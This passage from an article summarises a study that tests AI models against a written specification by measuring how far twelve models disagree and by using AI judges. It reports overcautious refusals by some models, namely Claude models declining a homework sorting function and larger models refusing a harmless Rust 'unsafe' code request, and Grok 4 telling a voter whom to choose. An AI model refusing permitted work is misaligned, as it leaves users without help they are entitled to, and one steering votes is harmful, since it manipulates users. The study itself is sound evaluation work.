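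They then took 1,000 requests from each of three groups and had Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether the answers of the five OpenAI models complied with the specification. In the next table, an answer fails if a majority of the judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Requests | All five comply | Some fail | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 22.8% | 1.1% |
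| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 57.1% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 77.0% | 5.1% |

When the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, at least one failed on 82.1% of requests, compared with 23.9% of random requests, so disagreement is a good sign that some model has broken a rule. Part of this increase is expected because answers spread across the whole scale are more likely to include one that goes too far.

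In the last column, the share of requests on which all five models failed rose 4.6 times. In a finer comparison, it rose from 0.7% at low disagreement to 9.7% at high disagreement. This is more surprising, because more varied answers should make it likelier that at least one complies. Zhang and colleagues attribute such cases to the specification. For example, one rule requires models to assume that users have good intentions, and others restrict dangerous information. If a request could serve either research or harm, answering it breaks the safety rules and refusing it breaks the rule on intentions.

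This explanation fits the examples they examined, but they do not report how many of the all-fail cases involve a contradiction. A pushy request may make the models disagree and also lead all five to break a clear rule. The five models also come from one company, so they may share a weakness.

All five models complied with the specification on 17.9% of requests, but their disagreements on these requests point to a different gap in it. In one case, a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence. All the models refused to explain how to make a firearm, but some suggested safer ways to protect oneself and others offered no alternatives. The specification allowed both kinds of answer, although suggesting alternatives is clearly more helpful.

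The judges are a weak point. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of 5,000 answers and o3 flagged 35.5%, and the two agreed on 67.5%. If they had flagged answers at random at those rates, they would have agreed on about 51%. Counting an answer as a failure when any judge flagged it raises the share of high-disagreement inputs on which all five models failed from 9.7% to 49.4%. The judge o3 was also one of the five models under test. Zhang and colleagues treat the judges' disagreements as further evidence that the rules are unclear, and the cases they examined mostly turned on how to read a rule.

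Comparing answers misses cases where all the models break a rule in the same way. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a violation, because the specification tells models to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. Others might say that the rule on factual accuracy should take priority.

With twelve models, a tester can also look for outliers. Zhang and colleagues defined an outlier as an answer at least 4 points away from those of nine or more of the other eleven models. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the most outliers. Some outliers were too compliant. For example, Grok 4 told an undecided voter to choose Kamala Harris. Others were too cautious, such as when three Claude models declined to write a simple sorting function for a student's homework.

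Less capable models were sometimes right when more capable ones were wrong. One user asked for a code example with "unsafe" types, a standard feature of the Rust programming language unrelated to hacking. The larger models refused, while the smaller ones correctly treated the request as harmless.
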